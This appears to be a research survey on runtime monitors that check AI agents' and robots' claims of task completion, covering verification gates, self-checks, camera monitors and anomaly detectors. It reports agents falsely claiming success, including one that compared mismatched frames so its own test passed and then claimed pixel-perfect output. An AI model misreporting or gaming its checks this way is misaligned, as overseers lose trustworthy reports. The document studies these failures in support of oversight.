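| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini reached more goals and reported nearly all of the additional ones correctly. It already tended to report what it had achieved, so it mainly needed help with the tasks themselves. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in about half of its episodes. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but only a few more correct ones. It took an average of 10.8 steps instead of 6.8 and ran out of steps more often. Qwen3.6-27B made slightly more false reports than before, but it also completed and correctly reported many more tasks.

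A model could use the signals to tell whether an action was possible, but not whether it had reached the goal. A robot can have a clear path and a lamp within reach without having turned the lamp on, so the model still had to judge the lamp's state from the image.

### StateAct's finish gate

StateAct, from Salesforce AI Research, is a system of AI agents that operates desktop software, mostly by running code that reads and changes files. When its main agent declares a task finished, a second agent called the finish gate inspects the result. The gate receives only the user's original instruction and access to the machine. It can run commands, read files and inspect web pages, but can't use the file editor to change anything. It doesn't receive the correct answers, and it never sees the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident closing message can't influence it.

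The gate has to find the real deliverable, which is the file, database or setting that the agent was instructed to change. In the calendar example, this is the calendar's database. If the only evidence of success is in a separate file that the agent made for itself, the gate rejects the result and tells the main agent what is missing so that it can try again. There are at most three rounds.

Yang, Jian and colleagues tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks. They compared the gate's last verdict on each task with the benchmark's grade.

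| Last verdict | Fully correct results | Imperfect results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |
| No verdict, because the agent never declared the task finished | 0 | 3 |

The gate rejected only one of the 29 fully correct results, and eight of its nine rejections were right. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, or about 90 percent. Fully correct work made up 28 percent of the results that reached the gate and 29 percent of those it passed, so a pass was almost no evidence that the work was fully correct.

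These figures cover only the last verdict, so they leave out errors the agent fixed after an earlier rejection. The gate sent back 28 tasks at least once, and six ended as full successes. With the gate switched off, the system completed 23.1 percent of tasks instead of 26.9 percent, a difference of about four tasks. The grading was also strict, since one wrong detail made a result imperfect. The average score with partial credit was 61.6 percent, so many of the results the gate wrongly passed were partly right.

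The gate is good at finding missing files, unsaved changes and results in the wrong place. The researchers examined all 79 remaining imperfect results and judged that the gate should have caught only 14. They attributed 38 mainly to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. Another 22 involved audio, video or real-time interaction that the model couldn't handle, or instructions with several valid meanings. They left five unclassified.

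The gate lets wrong values through because it works from the same documents as the main agent and can misread them in the same way. This common-cause failure occurs even though the gate never reads the agent's messages.

The gate can find a wrong value when it reads the sources differently than the agent did. In one task, the agent had to report the status of 40 sales leads. The gate recomputed all 40 statuses and found that the agent had taken one from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email that replaced the record and used it to correct the entry.

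A program written for a particular task can check values more reliably than the finish gate, because its author can build in the correct answer. But someone has to write such a program for every task, while the finish gate needs only the instruction. For everyday requests, the correct answer is usually unknown in advance, since otherwise the user might not need the agent.

### How well agents check their own work

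Many agents test their own work before they report it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these tests are. They studied ten models that work by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted each of 89 tasks from the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times.

For each run, the researchers found the first point at which the agent had a complete solution. They reran its commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test on the result. This showed whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it. They then compared this with the outcome of the agent's first round of checks.

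The agents checked their solutions in 99.5 percent of cases, although their standard instructions didn't tell them to. The table shows how useful the checks were.

| | Average of ten models | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution was correct | 31.9% | 49.2% | 12.0% |
| Wrong solutions in which the agent's check found an error | 61.4% | 49.6% | 69.8% |
| Solutions that passed the agent's check and were correct | 51.5% | 64.2% | 29.8% |
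| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 75.5% | 23.7% |
| Final result was correct | 57.3% | 78.7% | 26.6% |

When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 percent of the time on average. A pass was much weaker evidence, since only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

How reliable a pass is depends on how often the agent is right. GPT-5.5 missed a larger share of its errors than the small model Qwen3.5-9B, but its passes were more reliable. Out of 100 first solutions by GPT-5.5, about 49 were correct, and 45 of these passed. About 26 of the 51 wrong ones also passed, so 45 of 71 passes were right. For Qwen3.5-9B, about 11 correct and 27 wrong solutions passed, so fewer than a third of its passes were right. A stronger model may miss a larger share of its errors because it avoids the obvious ones.

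The checks still helped agents find and repair errors, and the share of correct results rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The detection figures cover only the first round of checks, and agents sometimes found an error later. Luo and colleagues also used three language models to decide where each first solution and check began. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, these models got the whole label right 77 to 87 percent of the time, so the figures are somewhat uncertain.

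Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, looked at what agents reported after their checks missed an error. They examined runs by the model Kimi K3 on 63 difficult command-line tasks. The software connecting the model to its tools, openJiuwen, prompted it to recheck every requirement before finishing. The model failed 45 of the tasks and wrote a final report in 35 of these. In all 35, it claimed to have verified every requirement.

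In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test, and the official tests failed on the same point. This review covers one model with one set of tools, and only the tasks it failed. Even so, it shows that a monitor can't use the words "all requirements verified" to tell finished work from unfinished work.

### Why self-made tests pass wrong results

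The agents in Li and colleagues' study didn't have the official tests, so they had to write their own from the instructions. Such a test can contain the same mistakes as the solution. The agent can also change the test when the solution fails, which hides the error without fixing it.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to design the circuits of a simple game console. The console's video output had to match a reference image exactly, but the agent didn't have that image, so it wrote a software model of the console and compared the circuit's output with the model's. At first it made real repairs, which cut the mismatch by more than 99%. To remove the rest, it compared frame 40 from the circuit with frame 60 from the model. These frames matched, so the agent reported that the output was correct to the pixel. The official test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

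openJiuwen's request to recheck the work didn't help. The agent spent seven more turns on it, used the same faulty comparison and reached the same conclusion. With different connecting software, the same model also wrote its own test for this task, but it kept looking until it had removed the fault, and it passed. The test an agent chooses is therefore part of what a monitor needs to examine. A monitor could record the test before the work starts and flag any later change to it. It should also run tests that the agent hasn't seen, where these exist.

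Training can make agents better at checking their work. Luo and colleagues had smaller models produce solutions and a stronger model check and repair them, then trained the smaller models on the stronger model's checks and repairs. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. An agent trained this way will report fewer errors as finished work, but its tests still aren't independent evidence that a task is finished.

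### RoboMonitor: checking a robot's work with cameras

A monitor for a physical robot can't read the final state from a file. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, built one that uses only camera images and the task instruction. The researchers, most of them at Siemens, trained it in two stages:

1. It learned from 25 hours of recorded robot work to predict how the scene would look after a given series of movements. This needed no labels.
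2. It then learned from a small number of recordings in which people had marked the phase of the task, any failure and the moment of completion.

The monitor uses images of the last eight moments from two or three cameras to estimate the current phase of the task (such as picking or placing), the probability that something has failed, and the probability that the task is complete. The control software then moves to the next step or starts a recovery procedure based on these estimates.

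The researchers tested the complete system in 40 simulated tool-sorting trials and 40 trials in which two real robot arms packed reels into a box.

| | Tool sorting (simulated) | Reel packing (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 11 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 of 11 | 13 of 15 |
| Unnecessary recoveries | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

On the real robot, three failures went undetected and two recoveries failed, which matches the five trials the system didn't complete. The monitor took about 0.2 seconds per estimate.

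These results are promising, but the samples are small. With 15 of 18 failures detected, the true detection rate could be between about 59 and 96 percent. Even if the monitor caused an unnecessary recovery in 7 percent of trials, it would have about a 5 percent chance of causing none in 40 trials. The paper also doesn't report how often the monitor declared a task complete too early, the error that matters most for a report of "finished".

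A separate test on recordings of four tasks was harder because it deliberately included many failed runs and changes in the robot's timing. The table gives the average precision, which would be 100 percent for a perfect monitor.

| Labelled recordings used for training | Detecting completion | Detecting failure |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 87.6% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 92.3% | 72.0% |

RoboMonitor learned to recognise completion from few examples but needed more to recognise failure. Completed tasks tend to look alike, while a robot can fail in many ways. With 52 recordings, a competing monitor called Robometer was better at detecting failures, scoring 59.4 percent, but RoboMonitor overtook it with 100 recordings. All four tasks were in the training data, so the test doesn't show how RoboMonitor would perform on a new one.

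RoboMonitor takes no data from the robot's controller, which makes its evidence more independent. But if the controller uses the same cameras, a dirty lens or blocked view can cause errors in both. The monitor also assigns a single phase to the whole robot at each moment, so it can't describe two arms working on different jobs.

### A failure detector for vision-language-action models

A growing number of robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector for these models. At every step, a small neural network uses the model's internal activations to calculate a failure score between 0 and 1.

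Training such a detector is difficult because a failed run usually begins with many correct movements. If a robot picks up a carrot and then drops it beside the bowl, only the last part of the run went wrong. Marking the exact moment of failure in every recording takes a lot of work, so the researchers labelled each run only as a success or a failure. They trained the detector to meet two aims:

- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
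- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should be higher than the average before it.

For the first aim, the penalty during training is

max(0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

With a margin of 0.5 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Because only the highest scores count, the detector doesn't learn to treat the robot's correct early movements as failures.

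Designers choose the largest share of successful runs that may trigger a false alarm. The method then uses a separate set of successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each step that keeps false alarms within that limit. This works only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. Park and colleagues report averages for limits of 15, 20 and 25 percent, and these limits would be high for a factory.

They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 50 percent.

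| Setting | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA model, simulated | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| π0 model, simulated | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 model, simulated | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| π0.5 model, real robot, cubes | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| π0.5 model, real robot, kitchen | 96.8% | 97.2% |

The rates of missed failures and false alarms added up to less than 6 percentage points on the new kitchen tasks but 57 points on the new simulated tasks with π0.5, so the real-robot results may not carry over to other settings.

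The detector took about a millisecond per step, while a general vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds. Speed matters because an early alarm can stop a robot before it drops something. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 71 percent for the vision-language model in the same test.

The detector's evidence comes from the model it monitors, as in MCAIR's method for AI agents. If the model mistakes a bowl for a plate, its activations may contain the same mistake, so the detector is better suited to warning of failure than to confirming success. After a run without an alarm, a separate camera or a weight sensor should still check that the carrot is in the bowl.

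### Outcomes that sensors cannot confirm

When the available sensors cannot confirm an outcome, engineers can add a sensor or a test. For example, one of RoboMonitor's four tasks was to insert an electronic component into a testing module. A camera can show that the component is in its slot, but not whether its metal contacts touch those of the module. An electrical test could confirm that. A camera can also show that a robot has tightened a bolt, but only a torque measurement can show how tightly.

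Other outcomes are harder to confirm because of what the claim says:

- **Claims about the future.** A repair may have stopped a leak today, but no measurement today can prove that it will last a year.
- **Claims that something is absent.** To confirm that a robot left no screws inside a machine, the monitor would have to inspect every place where one could be.
- **Results that a test would destroy.** Pulling a glued joint apart measures its strength but ruins it. Engineers can test a sample, which supports a claim about the batch but not about each joint.
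- **Results that depend on people.** A mail server can confirm that it accepted a message, but not that the recipient understood it.
- **Unclear goals.** If a user asks a robot to tidy a room, the monitor can measure where everything is without knowing whether the user would call it tidy.

Another person can sometimes settle the last two kinds of claim. In Advani's customer-service tests, false success was least common in the telephone company setting, where the customer could check the result. For the other kinds, a monitor can confirm part of the claim and state what it has tested. For the electronic component, a camera-only monitor could accurately report "component in the slot, electrical contact not tested".

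## How does a monitor separate dangerous anomalies from unusual but safe behaviour?

When no sensor can confirm an outcome, a monitor can still compare the situation with earlier ones and raise an alarm if it looks unusual. This approach needs no list of possible faults, but it can raise alarms about unusual situations that are harmless and miss dangerous ones that look normal.

### Four situations for a landing drone

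In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) tested a monitor on a small drone that had to land on a red box. Objects such as a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill lay on the ground nearby, and the drone had filmed this kind of clutter on earlier flights. Three of the situations in the table come from these tests, and the familiar but dangerous one is hypothetical.

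| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The red box is empty, with the usual clutter around it | The scene looks normal, but the drone misjudges its height above the box |
| Unusual | A keyboard, which the drone has never seen before, lies on the ground | Another drone is standing on the red box |

A monitor that reacts only to unusual scenes gives the correct result for the empty box and the occupied box, but it raises a false alarm about the keyboard and misses the height error. No threshold would catch the height error, because the camera image is the same as on a safe landing.

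### What an anomaly detector measures

The drone's detector shows why this happens. Image software lists the visible objects and where they are, such as "on the red box" or "on the ground". A language model then turns this text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares the new embedding *e* with the stored embeddings *e*ᵢ of earlier, safe scenes. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

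score = −max cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ),

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. If the closest earlier scene has a cosine of 0.97, the score is −0.97. With a threshold of −0.90, the monitor stays silent. If the closest match is only 0.82, the score of −0.82 exceeds the threshold and the monitor raises an alarm.

This calculation does not take harm into account. The keyboard and the second drone raise the score because neither appeared in the earlier recordings. Even ordinary scenes can cause alarms. In their text-based tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold above the scores of 95 percent of the stored scenes, so about one ordinary scene in 20 would exceed it.

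A dangerous scene can also resemble a safe one. In one of these tests, which used a simulated air taxi, a flying bird was normal but a large flock was not. The two descriptions are close in meaning, so they are harder to separate than those of a package and a smoking battery.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used a simulated cart that balances a pole to show that unfamiliar motion is not always dangerous. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. Under many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training but stayed well within both limits. On average, the controller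 handled changes in mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. A monitor that stopped the cart whenever its motion looked unfamiliar would have interrupted many safe runs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Monitors for neural networks often look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the network was trained on, on the assumption that the network will be wrong about them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should instead look for out-of-model-scope inputs, which are those the network gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

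If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which

*f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*).

Two models trained on the same photos can have different scopes, because one may recognise a dark photo that the other gets wrong. Whether the photo is out-of-distribution depends only on the training data, and the boundary is often unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened photos from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. As the photos got brighter, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. It isn't obvious which of these brightness levels made the photos out-of-distribution. If a monitor rejected every photo at the level where accuracy was 80.4 percent, it would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

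The researchers then tested how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They combined each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and used two types of neural network, which made 54 test scenarios. Some of the unfamiliar images contained new kinds of objects, some were blurred or otherwise altered, and some had small changes designed to fool the model. The researchers could simulate a perfect detector because they knew which images were unfamiliar.

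The detector did best on new kinds of objects, which the model always gets wrong because none of its labels are correct. Even there, it missed more than 7 percent of the model's errors in most scenarios, because the model also got some familiar images wrong. On altered images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

A monitor could miss a much larger share of errors in ordinary use than in a test. Suppose a model is wrong about 7 percent of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 1,000 of the 1,070 errors, or 93 percent. If ordinary use brings only ten unfamiliar images for every 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector catches 10 of 80 errors, or 12.5 percent.

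Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of model errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. During training, it records the range of the network's internal values for each class, and it later rejects any input whose values fall outside that range. The ranges are usually calculated from every training image, even those the network misclassifies. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

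The out-of-model-scope standard is better suited to checking reports, but it still doesn't measure danger. If a car misidentifies a parked van as a parked lorry, the error may not affect how it should drive. A monitor also can't apply the standard directly while the system runs, because it would need the correct answer, so it can only look for signs of an error.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

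Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied this distinction to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They built a monitor for each of three conditions:

- **Operating conditions.** This monitor uses the aircraft's position and angle to check that it is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.
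- **Unfamiliar images.** This one measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and amount of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training.
- **Signs of model error.** This one compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training, much as Outside-the-Box does.

The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. All columns except the last give shares of all images. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

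| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Signs of model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another. However, they rejected about 41 percent of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the missed errors from 20.2 to about 12 percent, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5 percent. The network was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images that passed all three monitors.

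The last column shows the reason. The network was wrong on 20 percent of all images and on 21 percent of those that the unfamiliarity monitor rejected, so a rejection was almost no evidence of an error. The monitor of the network's internal values did better, though most of its rejections were also mistaken. The operating-conditions monitor can be useful even when the network is right, because engineers may not want to rely on a network outside the conditions they designed it for.

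A second test used altered copies of the images. With the strongest brightening, the network was wrong on 60.5 percent of images, and the unfamiliarity monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error. In the densest fog, it rejected about 95 percent of images, although the network was right on 70 percent of those. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare.

With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, but the unfamiliarity monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors. The blur evidently had little effect on the four properties that this monitor measures. The monitor of internal values caught only 6 percent of the errors under strong noise. This monitor takes its evidence from the network, and the researchers suggest that the noise disturbed both.

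Researchers have concluded that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. Detecting unfamiliar images more accurately would not be enough to fix this, because the network often handles such images correctly.

### Predicting whether a safety condition will fail

Engineers can also define what counts as danger and have the monitor predict whether it will occur. Lin and colleagues did this for simulated cars. They used signal temporal logic, the rule language from the gripper example, to require that the car stay at least a set distance from every obstacle.

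At each step, the monitor uses the car's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five. It then calculates a robustness score for the rule on minimum distance by subtracting the required distance from the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle. If a small car must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls and its smallest predicted distance from them is 0.45 m, the score is 0.15 m.

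The prediction may be wrong, especially in unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor requires a safety margin. With a margin of 0.10 m, a score of 0.15 m raises no alarm. With a margin of 0.20 m, it does. The monitor sets the margin from its recent errors and aims for predictions that are too optimistic by more than the margin in 10 percent of steps. It adjusts a number δ after each step:

new δ = old δ + 0.005 × (0.1 − *e*)

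Here *e* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. A smaller δ means a wider margin. An error above the margin lowers δ by 0.0045, and each step without one raises δ by 0.0005, so it takes nine such steps to cancel one error.

Lin and colleagues prove that this method meets the 10 percent target on average over a long run, however much conditions change. The errors may still cluster where they do the most harm. In the experiments, the share of runs that met the safety condition dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

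A wider margin also causes more false alarms. The researchers therefore trained extra prediction models on cases with large prediction errors. The monitor keeps the old models and selects whichever model suits the car's recent motion. The table gives the monitor's recall and then its precision for violations of the safety condition.

| Method | Small car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | Small car, noisy laser readings | Race car, five other cars |
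|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| With an adaptive margin | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| With the margin and extra models | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The full method predicted nearly all violations, usually almost the maximum of five steps ahead. Its drawback is clearest in the race-car test, where about four in ten alarms were false. The extra models normally recovered some of the precision lost to the margin, but with missing laser beams they lowered precision from 92 to 76 percent while greatly improving recall.

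The training for that case also gave the most weight to runs that ended in a crash. Crashes are easy to produce in a simulator, but training for a real car would need another source of examples.

The method also depends on accurate status reports. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle without error. The missing beams affected the network that steered the car, but not the monitor. On a real car, a false position report could make the monitor miss an imminent collision. A monitor that predicts collisions also doesn't detect dangers that nobody has specified, such as a chemical spill on the road.

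### Taking the context into account

The same observation can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. A second drone is harmless on the ground but dangerous on the landing box, so the descriptions in Sinha and colleagues' system include each object's location. Similarly, whether resistance signals a problem while a robot screws on a cap depends on the phase of the task. Commonsense rules can also account for context, as in the example of the mailbox in a hurricane.

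Context can also help a monitor ignore irrelevant differences. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues tested a version that compared camera images without converting them to text. When its stored images included the routes in the test, it caught 86 percent of dangerous anomalies and raised a false alarm on 5 percent of normal scenes. When they removed images from every route that passed an anomalous object, the false-alarm rate rose to 57 percent because the monitor reacted to the look of an unfamiliar street. Sinha and colleagues report that differences in appearance did not affect the text-based version.

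A text description can leave out the hazard. If it says "helipad" and omits the ice on it, the monitor receives no sign of danger. The image software can also get the context wrong. In the simulator, it sometimes described real stop signs as "images of stop signs", so the main results for the text-based monitor used correct object lists from the simulator. A wrong context can hide a danger too. If a monitor wrongly infers that a cap is already on its threads, it will treat the resistance of a jammed cap as normal.

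### Updating what counts as normal

AWARE, the crane monitor, compares a machine's movement with a fixed reference learned from a few recorded runs. Beddow and colleagues define an anomaly as any change from how the machine initially moved. This definition doesn't distinguish a failing motor from a safe change in surroundings, so they warn that new terrain may trigger false alarms. For example, a mobile robot moves differently when it drives from concrete onto gravel, but it may still be safe.

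Engineers can add runs on gravel to the reference data. But automatic updates can also lead the monitor to treat a slowly developing fault as normal. Suppose a motor loses 0.5 percent of its strength each week and the monitor raises an alarm at 10 percent below normal. Compared with its original strength, the motor reaches that limit in week 22. If the monitor replaces its reference data every week, it never measures a loss of more than 0.5 percent, even though the motor has lost 23 percent of its strength after a year. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island, where a leaking valve had kept a drain pipe hot and the staff had become used to it.

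AWARE avoids part of this problem by predicting the crane's next movement from its initial estimate of the crane's properties. If it used its current estimate, the prediction would account for a weak motor and the error would shrink. A monitor can also keep an old reference alongside the updated one, so that it can detect both sudden and slow changes. Engineers can restrict updates to runs that independent evidence has shown to be safe.

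Lin and colleagues' monitor uses extra models to change how it predicts the car's motion, but the required distance from the wall stays the same. Gradual drift toward the wall therefore can't make the monitor accept a smaller distance as normal.

### A fast alarm and a slower judgment

Sinha and colleagues built AESOP, the system on the drone, to handle anomalies in two stages. A fast detector decides only whether a scene is unusual. If it is, a large language model receives a description of the scene and decides whether the drone should continue or switch to a fallback, such as landing elsewhere.

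The researchers tested several language models on unusual scenes for the simulated air taxi. Some scenes were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet.

| Language model | Dangerous scenes that led to a fallback | Harmless scenes that led to a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
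| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% |

These models date from 2023, so the figures don't show what a current model could do, but they illustrate the trade-off in adding a second judgment. Suppose the fast detector flags 1,000 scenes, of which 10 are dangerous. Without a second judgment, the drone would abandon its task unnecessarily 990 times. At the rates for GPT-4 with reasoning, it would do so only 99 times, but it would also continue into about one of the ten dangers.

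The language model can only confirm or dismiss alarms from the fast detector, so it never receives a danger that the detector misses because the scene looks familiar. AESOP also did poorly when Beddow and colleagues tried it on their crane, where a weak motor hardly changes a description of the scene. With cameras alone, its average precision was 0.24, far below AWARE's 0.77 and not much better than a random signal.

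The second judgment also takes much longer than the first. On the drone's hardware, the fast detector and its image software needed about 0.05 seconds. Over a network connection, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to give an answer with reasoning, and GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds. At 2.5 metres per second, a drone would travel 47 metres while it waited for GPT-4. The flights therefore used GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it had been less accurate in the air-taxi test.

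AESOP deals with the delay by planning several routes at once. Each recovery route ends in a safe area, and all of them share a first part long enough to cover the expected wait. While the drone follows this shared part, it can still reach any of the safe areas when the answer arrives. It usually slows down to keep them all within reach.

In 500 simulated scenarios that assumed the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds, a drone using AESOP always reached the area the model chose. It succeeded in 23 percent of scenarios with an earlier method that ignored the delay, and in 15 percent with a method that planned a route only after the danger appeared. These figures measure whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether the decision was right. AESOP's guarantee also fails if the model takes longer than expected to answer, and the researchers leave open what the drone should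 do then.

The flights with the real drone covered each kind of response. The drone landed on a blue box when another drone was on the red one, and hovered in a holding area when both boxes were occupied. When the keyboard triggered an alarm, the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. The flights demonstrated only a few scenarios, so they don't provide error rates.

### Preparing the judgment in advance

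FORTRESS, the system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does most of its slow work before an alarm. During normal operation, it uses large AI models to find possible landing places and list ways things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans a route to a safe place and avoids areas that match any item on the list.

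FORTRESS decides whether an area is dangerous by comparing the embedding of the area's description with the embedding of each listed danger. It flags the area if the description is closer to a danger than nearly all known safe descriptions are. For example, a person and a ladder may each be safe for a robot to approach, but "person on a ladder" is close to "worker injury". This method measures resemblance to a particular danger, whereas AESOP's fast detector measures only distance from past experience.

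Ganai and colleagues tested this on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. They compared three embedding models, each given a list of about ten dangers, with language models that judged each description directly.

| Method | Unsafe descriptions flagged | Safe descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
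| o4-mini, judging directly | 100% | 70% |
| o3-mini, judging directly | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 89% | 40% |

FORTRESS with Qwen2 had the best average of the two rates, but it missed 18 percent of the unsafe descriptions, while o4-mini missed none. Which is better depends on whether a missed danger or an unnecessary detour is worse. Among the embedding models, Voyage AI's did best on descriptions for boats and OpenAI's on those for cars, while Qwen2 was the weakest of the three on both. An engineer would need examples of unsafe scenes to choose between these models, and such examples are usually scarce.

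The preparation makes the response much faster. In advance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 15.7 seconds to list possible dangers for the drone, and another model took 5.8 seconds to find landing places. After an alarm, checking for dangers took 0.01 seconds and planning the route took 1.3 seconds on average.

Anything prepared in advance can be incomplete or out of date. A danger that resembles nothing on the list may go undetected, although longer lists of up to 50 items generally improved the results. The model also sometimes suggested unsafe landing places near people or cars. FORTRESS treats each dangerous area as a fixed circle, so it doesn't account for moving vehicles or spreading fires.

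### Responses short of stopping

A monitor doesn't have to choose between ignoring an anomaly and stopping the machine. It can record the event for later review, ask a person, slow the machine down or stop it. The best choice depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it could do and what the response itself costs:

expected cost = cost of the response + probability of danger × harm that remains

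The following table uses invented losses for a mobile robot. A collision at full speed causes a loss of 1,000 units. Slowing down loses 2 units in time and reduces the loss from a collision to 300, while stopping loses 30 and reduces it to 50.

| Response | Danger 0.1% likely | Danger 2% likely | Danger 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and continue | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Slow down | 2.3 | 8 | 62 |
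| Stop | 30 | 31 | 40 |

Recording has the lowest expected loss at the lowest probability of danger, slowing down at 2 percent and stopping at 20 percent. To choose between these responses, the monitor needs a probability of danger, which an anomaly score doesn't provide. Engineers have to estimate it from past alarms by checking how often similar scores preceded real harm.

A monitor can simply record anomalies that are probably harmless and easy to correct later, such as the disputed alarm about the file that npm normally creates. Asking a person works only if someone is ready to answer and the machine can wait safely. In Tempe, the Uber car relied on an operator who was looking at her phone. Slowing the machine down while asking gives the person more time to answer, and does little harm if the anomaly turns out to be a harmless object such as a keyboard.

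Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. If this raised the penalty for stopping in the table from 30 to 200 units, slowing down would be the best response even to the 20 percent danger. A drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air, and hovering uses up its battery. A crane that halts abruptly can set its load swinging. For each machine, engineers have to define a safe fallback in advance and check that the machine can still reach it.

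Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If the agent is moving customer records from one database to another, an interruption may leave some records in both and others in neither. A monitor that detects something unusual could let the agent finish or undo the current batch, then hold the next one until a person has looked at it.

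## How reliable are the monitors themselves?

Slowing a robot down or holding back an agent's next batch delays work, so it matters how often the alarms that trigger these measures are correct. This depends as much on how common false reports are as on the monitor itself.

### One monitor in two settings

Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of false reports and wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones. The table shows how it would perform on 100,000 reports if 0.1 percent of them were false and if 37 percent were. The second figure is the share of coding agents' reports that Yang and colleagues found unfaithful.

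| | 1 in 1,000 false | 37% false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 100 | 37,000 |
| False reports caught | 95 | 35,150 |
| True reports flagged | 999 | 630 |
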